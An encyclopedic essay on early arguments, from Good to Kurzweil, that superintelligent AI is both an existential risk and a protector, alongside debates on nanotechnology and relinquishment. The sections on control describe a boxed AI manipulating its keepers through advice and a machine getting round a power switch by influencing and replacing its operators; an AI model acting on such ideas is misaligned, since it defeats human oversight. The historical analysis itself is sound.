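# Early arguments that advanced AI is both a catastrophic risk and a remedy for other risks

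## The two-sided claim and the ideas behind it

Since the 1960s a small number of writers have argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity, but could also protect it from almost every other threat to its survival. The best-known version of this argument is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky concluded that someone should build a safe machine of this kind before anyone builds an unsafe one, though he now campaigns against building such machines at all.

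The fear by itself is much older. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines ruled them. Hope came later, from writers such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought in 1959 that machines able to design better machines might bring either utopia or extermination.

The simplest form of the argument starts from the premise that people dominate other species because they invent and plan better. A machine that far surpassed people at both could do things that people could neither do themselves nor prevent. Such ability serves good and bad goals equally well. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed technologies that such a machine would probably develop quickly, including an end to ageing and disease and weapons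 able to disarm a nuclear power. A machine with good aims could use those weapons to end the danger of nuclear war, while one with bad aims could use them to remove the last human means of resisting it. Whether advanced AI helps or harms human survival then depends on which machine people build, when they build it and who builds it.

This symmetry holds only for an extremely capable machine. Destroying something often takes less skill than protecting it, so a much less capable system might help someone design a plague without being able to stop one. The argument doesn't rule out a long period in which AI adds danger faster than it adds protection.

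### The people and the mailing lists

Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, was twenty when he helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he described the technologies and efforts that would lead to a smarter-than-human intelligence. Soon afterwards, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked what design would make such a mind benevolent. He came to use "Friendly AI" for both an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way, and the study of how to build one.

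Bostrom supplied much of the argument's vocabulary in papers from the late 1990s on. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and edited the 2008 volume with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began with the mission of building safe advanced AI, according to Burden (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the institute later described its aim differently, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

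Many of the ideas first appeared in e-mail. The Extropians list, which opened in 1991, brought together enthusiasts for using technology to extend human life and ability. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that the list's members argued over ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it is hard to say who thought of what first. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, for people who already took smarter-than-human AI seriously. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly.

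These writers belonged to a small circle. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in 2003, and Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom for comments on the draft of his chapter. Because they had spent years persuading one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers would be.

### The terms of the argument

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He classed even a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from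 it.

Under this definition, risk is relative to what people know. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. A technology that nobody has built can therefore count as an existential risk. The definition covers lost potential as well as extinction, so a humanity that survives but never develops advanced technology has, in Bostrom's terms, suffered an existential disaster too. Anyone who accepts this can favour delaying a dangerous technology, but the definition itself rules out a permanent end to technological progress. A reader who would be content with a safe and modest future therefore has reason to object to the definition.

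Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence goes well beyond that. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and social skills. With such social skills, a superintelligence could outdo people at persuasion and political manoeuvre as well as at mathematics, which is why these writers doubted that its makers could simply keep it confined. The definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve what no individual could but are not single intellects.

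An intelligence explosion is one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Bostrom described the steps in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). A machine intelligence good enough at programming and easy enough to modify creates a smarter version of itself, which then makes a further improvement more quickly. If each cycle is shorter than the last, radical superintelligence might arrive within weeks or even hours.

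The two-sided claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence that took fifty years to develop could still save or ruin humanity. An explosion would affect how many such minds there would be. If one system pulls far ahead within days, the future may depend on that system's goals alone. If many systems improve gradually and side by side, no single system determines the outcome, and their makers and governments have time to correct mistakes.

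### Why self-copying machines seemed the greater danger

Apart from AI, the technology that most alarmed these writers around 2000 was molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler had set out the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes it as the use of very small, mobile "assemblers" to build things, and distinguishes it from the ordinary nanotechnology of carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes. An assembler would use chemicals and energy to build an object from a design, atom by atom, and the object could be another assembler.

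The fear came from this last property. A machine that copies itself from common materials needs to escape only once to cause damage far beyond the one place a bomb destroys. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Popular writers called this the gray goo problem. Bostrom worried less about such an accident than about deliberate misuse, because careful engineers could prevent the accident, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. Misuse was harder to prevent by design. In 2002 he ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, with nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion.

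Bostrom gave two main reasons for putting it first. First, a destructive replicator looked considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against replicators, so the replicator would probably exist for some time before the defence did. Second, the usual methods of arms control would work badly during that period. Inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that process it, but nanotechnology would need neither rare materials nor big factories, and if a ban failed once, it might be impossible to restore.

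States were a danger as well as terrorists. In the late 1990s, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that self-copying factories would upset the balance that nuclear weapons had created. A country that owned them could repeatedly double its arsenal at little cost. Each rival would have a reason to start its build-up before the others and, once the arsenals were large, to strike first. Gubrud's paper contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and treats AI as part of the problem, because weapons production fully automated by AI would be just as destabilising. Gubrud expected the same two technologies as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, but his remedy was an international security system with arms control and verification rather than either technology.

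Both seemed likely to arrive in the same few decades, so their order was worth arguing about. Gubrud expected assemblers and AGI early in the twenty-first century. Bostrom estimated the computing power AI would need from the brain, which has about 10^11 neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses, carrying signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. That gave roughly 10^17 operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated from the retina and arrived at 10^14. With computing speed doubling every 12 to 18 months, the lower figure implied that the best supercomputers would match a brain between 2004 and 2008, and the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. These dates are for hardware only, and progress in software was much less certain.

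By 2008 the two dangers stood level, at least among people who studied such things. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answers included these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
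| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Oddly, in the row for AI, the median for a billion deaths equals the median for extinction, as though an AI disaster that large would almost always kill everyone. The exact figures deserve little weight because the survey was informal, the authors left out blank answers that may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe are not a random sample even of experts. The survey is better evidence of what this community feared than of what was likely to happen.

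### Three claims that need separate support

Asked what governments should do, some of the participants proposed not funding nanotechnology or AI. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the technologies would be in the right hands and available for use against other catastrophic risks. That second recommendation packs together three claims:

1. Advanced AI could help humanity against other existential risks.
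2. Advanced AI should come before other dangerous technologies, above all molecular nanotechnology.
3. A particular group should therefore build it.

The claim that AI could help is the easiest of these to defend. It nearly follows from Bostrom's definition, because a mind better than the best scientists and strategists would be better at finding vaccines and keeping the peace. But the definition covers only the machine's abilities and leaves its goals open. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence whose top goal was friendly would keep that goal, because abandoning it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He specified that the machine must have a definite goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. Humans mostly lack such a structure, and a machine that learns its behaviour from examples may lack one too.

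The case for developing AI before nanotechnology has to show that AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. It must also show that people can change the order in which the two arrive, and that hurrying would not make the AI more likely to go wrong. A friendly superintelligence's ability to cure every disease would not establish any of this. Bostrom advised developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care takes time, and he did not say how much speed was worth giving up for how much safety. Someone who agreed with him about everything AI might do could still conclude that it should come late, solely because they weighed speed and safety differently.

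Whether a particular group should build a superintelligence depends on facts about people and institutions. The group needs reason to think that it would build one more safely than whoever would otherwise get there first, and that its work would not spur rivals on or help them catch up. It also has to get far enough ahead for its choices to matter. Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead in nanotechnology, and expected several to develop it at about the same time. If AI developed the same way, one careful group would not be enough. Bostrom's 2003 paper recommends developing superintelligence early but does not say who should build it, and it lists among the dangers that the creators might design it to serve only themselves. That danger grows with the machine's power, so the stronger the case that AI could rescue humanity, the more evidence a group needs to show that it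 can be trusted to build it.

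## Machines as a condition of human survival, 1965 to 1999

The claim that people need a superintelligent machine to survive is older than the fear of nanotechnology. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, made it in 1965. Over the next three decades, several writers repeated the claim or independently reached a similar one, and some supported it much better than others.

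### Good's sentence and his second thoughts

Good came to the subject through neural networks. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on the perceptron, a device that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), is mostly about neurons and Rosenblatt's designs, and discusses the consequences of building such machines only at the end. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He thought an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

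Good didn't explain how anyone would put the right aim into a machine, and his definition of learning doesn't either. He defines learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for reaching it. The organisation learns when it uses experience to improve the procedure. In "type II" learning, it improves the method by which it improves its procedures, and so on upwards. This is a fair sketch of how a machine might make itself better at reaching its aim, but it takes the aim as given at every level.

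Good's one practical suggestion was to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition to intelligent machines and give people a chance to adapt. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no useful machines to having a great many. The mathematician John von Neumann had similarly said in 1949 that machines which build other machines have a critical size, above which the process can become explosive.

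Six years later, Good seemed to feel more urgency. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass any person in every intellectual activity, which is close to what Bostrom later called superintelligence. In the next sentence, he wrote that people would need to understand more about the brain to design such a machine. He did not explain there why survival should depend on it.

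Good comes closest to giving a reason elsewhere in the paper, where he remarks that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes Good to have had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, and suggests that Good, having seen computers help to defeat Germany, would naturally look to a computer again. This is a plausible explanation of why Good held his view, but it doesn't support the view. To support his claim that people will die out without the machine, Good needed to show that some danger would otherwise put an end to humanity, and that no lesser remedy would prevent it. His remark that machines might solve social problems shows neither. In 1962 he had also pointed out that the machines would cause some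 of those problems themselves, such as overpopulation once they had eliminated disease.

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, because designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it would surpass people. He also answered an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a man when it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with an ordinary mind would not be worth the money, but thought that for about double the cost it would probably be ultraintelligent. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000, but none was.

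In the paper's best-known line, Good calls such a machine the last invention that people will ever have to make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it. People who quote the line often leave out the proviso. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth ends the sentence at "make". This makes Good look like a simple optimist, which he wasn't, but the proviso is also rather odd. People have reason to trust the machine's instructions only if it is docile, and in that case they already control it well enough to get an honest answer. Its makers must therefore have solved a good part of the control problem before they can ask the machine for help with it.

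Good changed his mind late in life. In 1998, shortly before receiving an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he wrote a short biographical note in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it only when Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy after Good's death. In the note, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, noted that it dated from the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

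The note is too brief to refute anything, and it leaves open whether Good had stopped believing that the machine could help. The one reason it gives had long been in print. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage published by Maxwell Cade in 1966, the year after Good's paper. Cade expected any country led by a superior machine to quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later somebody would build one. He argued that a government that limited the data it gave the machine would get poor advice, while one that set no limits would in effect hand over the country. Other countries would then have to do the same or submit. In both Cade's argument and Good's note, countries could put machines in charge without wanting to, as long as each feared the others more than its own machine.

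### Moravec's argument from growth

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate of the brain's computing power Bostrom used, supplied the reasoning that Good had left out. In *Mind Children* (1988) he accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, since even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them. He then asked why anyone should rush to build them, and answered that people have very little choice if their culture is to remain viable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

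1. Disasters come at random, and given enough time one will come that is large enough to destroy any culture that stays as it is. Moravec's examples include a deadly virus, an asteroid, the expansion of the sun and an invasion from the stars.
2. Larger disasters happen less often than smaller ones.
3. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture can detect and withstand larger disasters.
4. A culture that keeps growing is therefore exposed only to rarer and rarer events, and if it grows fast enough it may survive for ever.
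5. Intelligent machines are the way to grow that fast, so they are worth their danger.

The fourth step is sound, but it depends heavily on growth being "fast enough". Suppose the risk of destruction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of lasting *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero even though each century is safer than the last. If the risks instead fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half. Growth therefore gives a culture a lasting chance of survival only if the danger falls quickly enough for the risks to add up to a finite total. In the passage that later writers quote, Moravec did not estimate how fast a culture would grow or how fast the danger would fall, and he did not rule out that a human culture spread over several planets would grow fast enough on its own.

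Moravec wrote about the survival of a culture. As his title suggests, he thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would inherit that culture. By his standard, it would survive even if the machines displaced people altogether and went on growing. Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves some room for the same result, because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to human beings. Someone who wants people, or their own grandchildren, to survive can accept every step of Moravec's argument and still find no reason in it to build the machines.

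Moravec's argument also doesn't show that anyone needs to hurry. Most of the disasters he describes are natural. The death of the sun is billions of years away, and humanity's survival so far suggests that other natural causes of extinction are unlikely to strike in any given century. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction had been 1% per century, the odds of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. At 0.1%, they would have been about one in twenty. On these figures, a delay of a hundred years would add perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of natural extinction, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because only a species that survived could make the calculation. If people could use that century to reduce the risk from the machines by more than that, then by Moravec's own reasoning they should wait.

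### Drexler's replicators and shields

The calculation is different for dangers that people create, because those can grow within decades. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler had already written about the two that most worried this circle, self-copying assemblers and thinking machines. He treated them together as threats both to people and to life on Earth. He wrote that machines were evolving much faster than organisms, and he saw no reason to think that plants, bacteria or human brains were anywhere near the best that physics allows.

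Drexler was at least as worried about governments. He argued that nanomachines and AI could help a state seize and govern a territory, whereas a bomb can only destroy one. He also argued that even a cruel government has some reason to keep its subjects alive, because rulers have always depended on the work of the people they rule. A state whose machines did all the work would no longer have that reason.

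Drexler's remedy was an "active shield" modelled on the immune system. Nanomachines spread through the environment would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. Such a shield would be extremely hard to design, because it would have to recognise replicators that nobody had seen before and act wherever they appeared, without harming living things or becoming a menace itself. Drexler looked to automated engineering for help. He distinguished technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which understands people and can talk with them. He thought an AI might run about a million times faster than a human brain on the hardware nanotechnology would make possible, so that work that would take human engineers centuries might take hours.

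Drexler's case is more definite than Good's or Moravec's because he named both the danger and the defence, and said what AI would contribute to the defence. It also requires less capable AI. A system that can design hardware need not be good at politics or persuasion, so on Drexler's account technical AI might provide the defence without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. But automated design would help an attacker just as much, and the attacker would still have the easier task, as Bostrom later warned. Drexler therefore hoped that democracies would lead the field and use their lead to build shields before anyone else could build weapons. His case for AI as a protector depends on that lead, which he could recommend but could not show would exist.

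### Vinge on whether anyone could stop

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought it hardly mattered whether people should build such machines, because he expected them to do so anyway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk he gave at a NASA symposium in 1993, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He called this event the Singularity and insisted that superhuman intelligence was its defining feature. Without it, he thought, accelerating progress would bring only a glut of new technology.

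Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never come, perhaps because machines cannot think or because the brain is far more powerful than people suppose. But if it was possible, he argued, it would happen. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is Cade's argument with companies added to the countries. It is a strong reason to doubt that one country's ban would work. Against a ban that all the main countries could verify it is much weaker, and Vinge did little more than assert that even governments in deadly fear of the outcome would carry on. (Bill Joy, a computer scientist, made the case for giving up such technologies in 2000.)

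Vinge also looked for a gentler route, in which people might amplify their own minds instead of building a separate one. They could do this through better computer networks, close teamwork between people and machines, and eventually direct links between computers and the brain. He expected this to be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind and engineers would only have to build on the result. Another advantage is that an amplified person begins with human motives, so nobody has to create them from scratch.

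Vinge had hoped that this route would turn out to be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it was. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite, and Vinge agreed that evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. Some human motives are tolerable only because no single person has much power. Amplification therefore replaces the problem of a machine's goals with the older problem of what powerful people do to everyone else. Vinge concluded only that the idea deserved study as an extra option.

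### Yudkowsky's early essays

Eliezer Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and drew a more cheerful conclusion. At seventeen he published the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he later revised several times. It opens by supposing that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as clever as people take over the research. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. These periods (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years) add up to four years, by which time the calculated speed is infinite.

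Yudkowsky used the sum to show how badly a smooth forecast breaks down once the researchers themselves speed up, and did not believe that speed would literally become infinite. Even for that purpose, the sum assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Chip factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, however fast the people or machines in charge can think, so each doubling has a minimum time. Growth may still be very fast under that limit, but it no longer becomes infinite by a fixed date.

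Yudkowsky wanted to hurry for humanitarian reasons. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted to end death, poverty and dictatorship. If a superintelligence could do that, each day of delay would mean 150,000 more deaths. But the same reasoning limits how much danger haste can justify. About six billion people were alive in 1999, so roughly one person in 40,000 died each day. Counting only those people, finishing a day earlier would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of killing everyone by less than 1 in 40,000. For finishing a year earlier, the limit is about 0.9 percentage points. The death toll is therefore a good reason not to waste time, but it can't justify adding even one percentage point of risk for each year gained. Yudkowsky could set this limit aside only because he thought the danger was small, or at least that people couldn't do much about it.

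He explained his reasons most clearly in a 1999 essay, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life*. He reasoned that if no goals are really worth pursuing, it makes no difference what anyone does, so a person deciding how to act can ignore that possibility. If some goals are worth pursuing, people do not know for certain which, and a much greater intelligence would be better placed to find out. He concluded that the sensible thing to do in the meantime is to create that intelligence. His argument did not depend on the superintelligence being kind to people, because he thought that whatever it discovered to be right would be right.

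The argument is neater than most earlier ones, but it has a fairly obvious flaw. A mind that is very good at working out what is worth doing may not want to try, and if it does find out, it may not care. People often know what they ought to do and do something else. The argument works only if any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to want what is right. Yudkowsky more or less took this for granted in 1999, and he was still in a hurry to build such a mind when he helped found the Singularity Institute the following year.

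### Assertion, argument and the missing theory of safety

The central claim, that people will not survive without the machine, had the least support. Good only asserted it. Moravec argued for it, but he was concerned with the survival of a culture over a span of time in which a century hardly counts. Drexler described a specific danger and a specific use for AI, but the danger came from a technology that did not exist. These writers made a stronger case that machines that design machines could improve quickly and that rivalry would keep people building them. Neither of those claims implies that the machines would protect people, and on the whole they make it harder to see how anyone would keep control.

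These early writers had suggestions about control but no theory of it. Besides docility, Good considered a power switch. Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and argued that being ready to cut off the electricity would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, just as they do with politicians. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that by 1982 he was wondering whether to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, since philosophers had made so little progress in 2,500 years.

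Drexler preferred to seal the system off, examine what it produced and use only what looked safe. Vinge did not believe this could work. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In three years of the prisoner's time, about a minute and a half for the masters, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. Thinking faster does not by itself give the prisoner knowledge of the outside world, so the comparison is less decisive than Vinge thought. But masters who protect themselves by refusing all advice get nothing from their prisoner, which is the dilemma Cade had described for governments.

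Vinge also considered building rules into the mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. He expected that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He did not measure this loss of ability, and nobody could have, because nobody knew how to build either kind of machine. Yudkowsky's 1999 proposal avoided the loss by letting the machine use its own intelligence to choose its goals, which would work only if intelligence leads to good goals by itself.

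## Give up the technology or build benevolent AI, 2000 to 2005

In April 2000, while Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to build a superintelligence, Bill Joy called on scientists to stop work that could lead to engineered plagues, self-copying machines or robots more intelligent than people. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and one of the best-known engineers in the computer industry. He made his case in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a long essay in *Wired* magazine. Several people who responded shared his fears but thought his remedy was hopeless. Some of them ended up proposing that people protect themselves with the kind of machine Joy wanted nobody to build.

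### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Joy had tried out the argument in October 1999 in a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy 2000). He said that the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century often required large works such as uranium plants, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. He expected the dangerous technologies of the next century (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) to be small, portable and usable by small groups. In the essay he went further, writing that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes his phrase for the result, "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

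In the Salon interview *Killjoy* (2000), Joy listed seven reasons these technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear ones. Progress was very fast, nobody could foresee where it would lead, and the line between machines and living things was blurring. His other four reasons matter more to his argument. Two were familiar fears about things that copy themselves, that a single release can do enormous harm and that nobody can call it back. Another was that companies rather than armies were developing the technology, and they expected to make a lot of money from it. Finally, once the work was reduced to handling information, anyone with a fast enough personal computer could do it.

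Joy pointed out that in the nuclear age only two governments had been able to destroy civilisation. He thought managing many companies with that power would be difficult but conceivable, and managing every person in the world with it would be inconceivable. A rough calculation supports his view. If one person in a million would release a deadly plague given the means, a world of six billion people contains about 6,000 who would. Governments can't negotiate with 6,000 unknown people or deter them as the two superpowers deterred each other.

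Joy was less consistent about whom he feared. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies. But in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year, he was more concerned about a normal business venture that had a disastrous outcome nobody foresaw. The difference affects the remedy. A government can license and inspect companies, which are easy to find and have something to lose, but it can find a lone attacker only by watching many innocent people.

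Joy's remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to limit the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (Markoff 2000). Arms control usually bans a weapon but leaves scientists free to study the science behind it. Joy argued that such a ban would come too late, because anyone who had the knowledge could make the weapon. He cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. To make verification possible, he wanted scientists to adopt a strict code of ethics similar to the Hippocratic oath.

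An oath does little to restrain the rare person who wants to start a plague, since that person can lie when taking it. It might do more to make colleagues speak up, because someone who works in a laboratory every day notices things a visiting inspector would miss. But this helps only where people work in teams, and one of Joy's worst cases was somebody working alone at a computer.

Joy did not claim to have a finished policy. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. He suggested to Salon that companies might hold secret patents on dangerous discoveries, but admitted that this could make matters worse. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT Require Insurance for Risky Research* describes his later, milder proposals, under which insurance costs might put a reckless firm out of business and a professional guild could refuse to give it genetic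 data. These measures don't require worldwide agreement on which knowledge is too dangerous, but they don't affect anyone who can do without insurers and investors.

Samuel Butler, in the 1863 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, had written that people were daily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would come to serve machines as intellect had served people. He demanded that people destroy all machines. Joy, who insisted that he was no Luddite, wanted to keep most technology, so he faced the harder problem of deciding what to give up. Butler also had to choose a cutoff when he imagined people carrying out his plan. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation destroys every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure its citizens reach after a series of compromises.

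### What earlier restraints achieved

Biological weapons are a better precedent for Joy's proposal than some of his critics allowed, because the United States gave up a whole class of weapon that it knew how to make. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975.

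But the treaty had no means of investigation or enforcement. James Hughes, a public policy scholar, stressed this weakness in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007). The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and outside scientists could not establish the truth until the 1990s. Cheating on most weapons treaties gives a country an advantage, but a single violation of a treaty on self-copying weapons may be enough to cause the disaster the treaty was supposed to prevent.

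Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected their draft, partly to protect biotechnology companies' commercial secrets and partly to protect its own biodefence research. (The United States left only the talks and is still a party to the treaty, though Hughes writes that it withdrew from the convention itself.) The weapons had almost no commercial value, so giving them up had meant little commercial loss. But verifying the ban meant letting inspectors into a valuable industry that uses the same equipment, so commercial interests mattered much more.

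Hughes concluded that complete bans on technologies with both good and bad uses have never been politically feasible. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect and punish, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This aim is reasonable, but much of his own evidence suggests it would be hard to achieve. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of its nuclear facilities "anytime, anywhere", and a nuclear plant is far easier to find than a flask of bacteria.

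Molecular biologists set a different kind of precedent. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. They continued to rule out a few experiments.

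Asilomar supports Joy on one point, since the scientists stopped before anyone was harmed and without being legally required to. But the pause lasted less than a year, and its purpose was to let the research go on safely. It was also fairly easy to arrange, because few laboratories could do the experiments and no company yet depended on the results. Herbert Boyer and Robert Swanson founded the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, in 1976, and by 1982 US regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. By then they had also relaxed many of the research rules, because the feared accidents had not happened. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence of whether scientists would give up work that was both very profitable and very dangerous.

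Governments have occasionally banned something profitable. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could sell substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for genetics or AI as a whole, though there may well be one for a particular dangerous design. This suggests that Joy's remedy is most likely to work when it is narrow and adopted before an industry has grown up around the technology.

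### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped convince Joy that the dangers were real, and he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil rejected giving up whole fields of research. He explained his reasons at greater length to a committee of the US Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003).

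Kurzweil's main argument was that a ban on nanotechnology would either require a totalitarian state or make the technology more dangerous. He told the committee that nanotechnology results from hundreds of projects making things smaller for unrelated reasons, by steps that are each harmless, rather than from a single field that a government could close. Stopping them all would mean stopping nearly all technology. A weaker ban would drive the work underground, leaving the expertise with terrorists and other irresponsible people instead of the responsible scientists who might have built defences. Kurzweil also thought a broad ban cruel, because people with cancer were waiting for treatments that come from the same biotechnology as the weapons, and he called it "economic suicide" for any country that tried it alone.

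The first half of the dilemma works for nanotechnology in a very broad sense, which by Kurzweil's definition already included ordinary computer chips, but not for machines that copy themselves in the open. Nobody needs such machines to make smaller chips, so a government could ban them without stopping much else.

The second half of Kurzweil's objection depends on how hard the banned technology is to make. If it takes a large team and an expensive plant, few groups could build it in secret, and a ban would slow them considerably. If it takes only knowledge and a computer, as Joy believed, a ban would hardly slow them. Joy's own account of the danger therefore strengthens Kurzweil's objection, because the ease of making a weapon gives people more reason to ban it but also makes the ban less effective. Joy may have overstated that ease, at least for nanotechnology. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough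 to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but by the end of 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose one.

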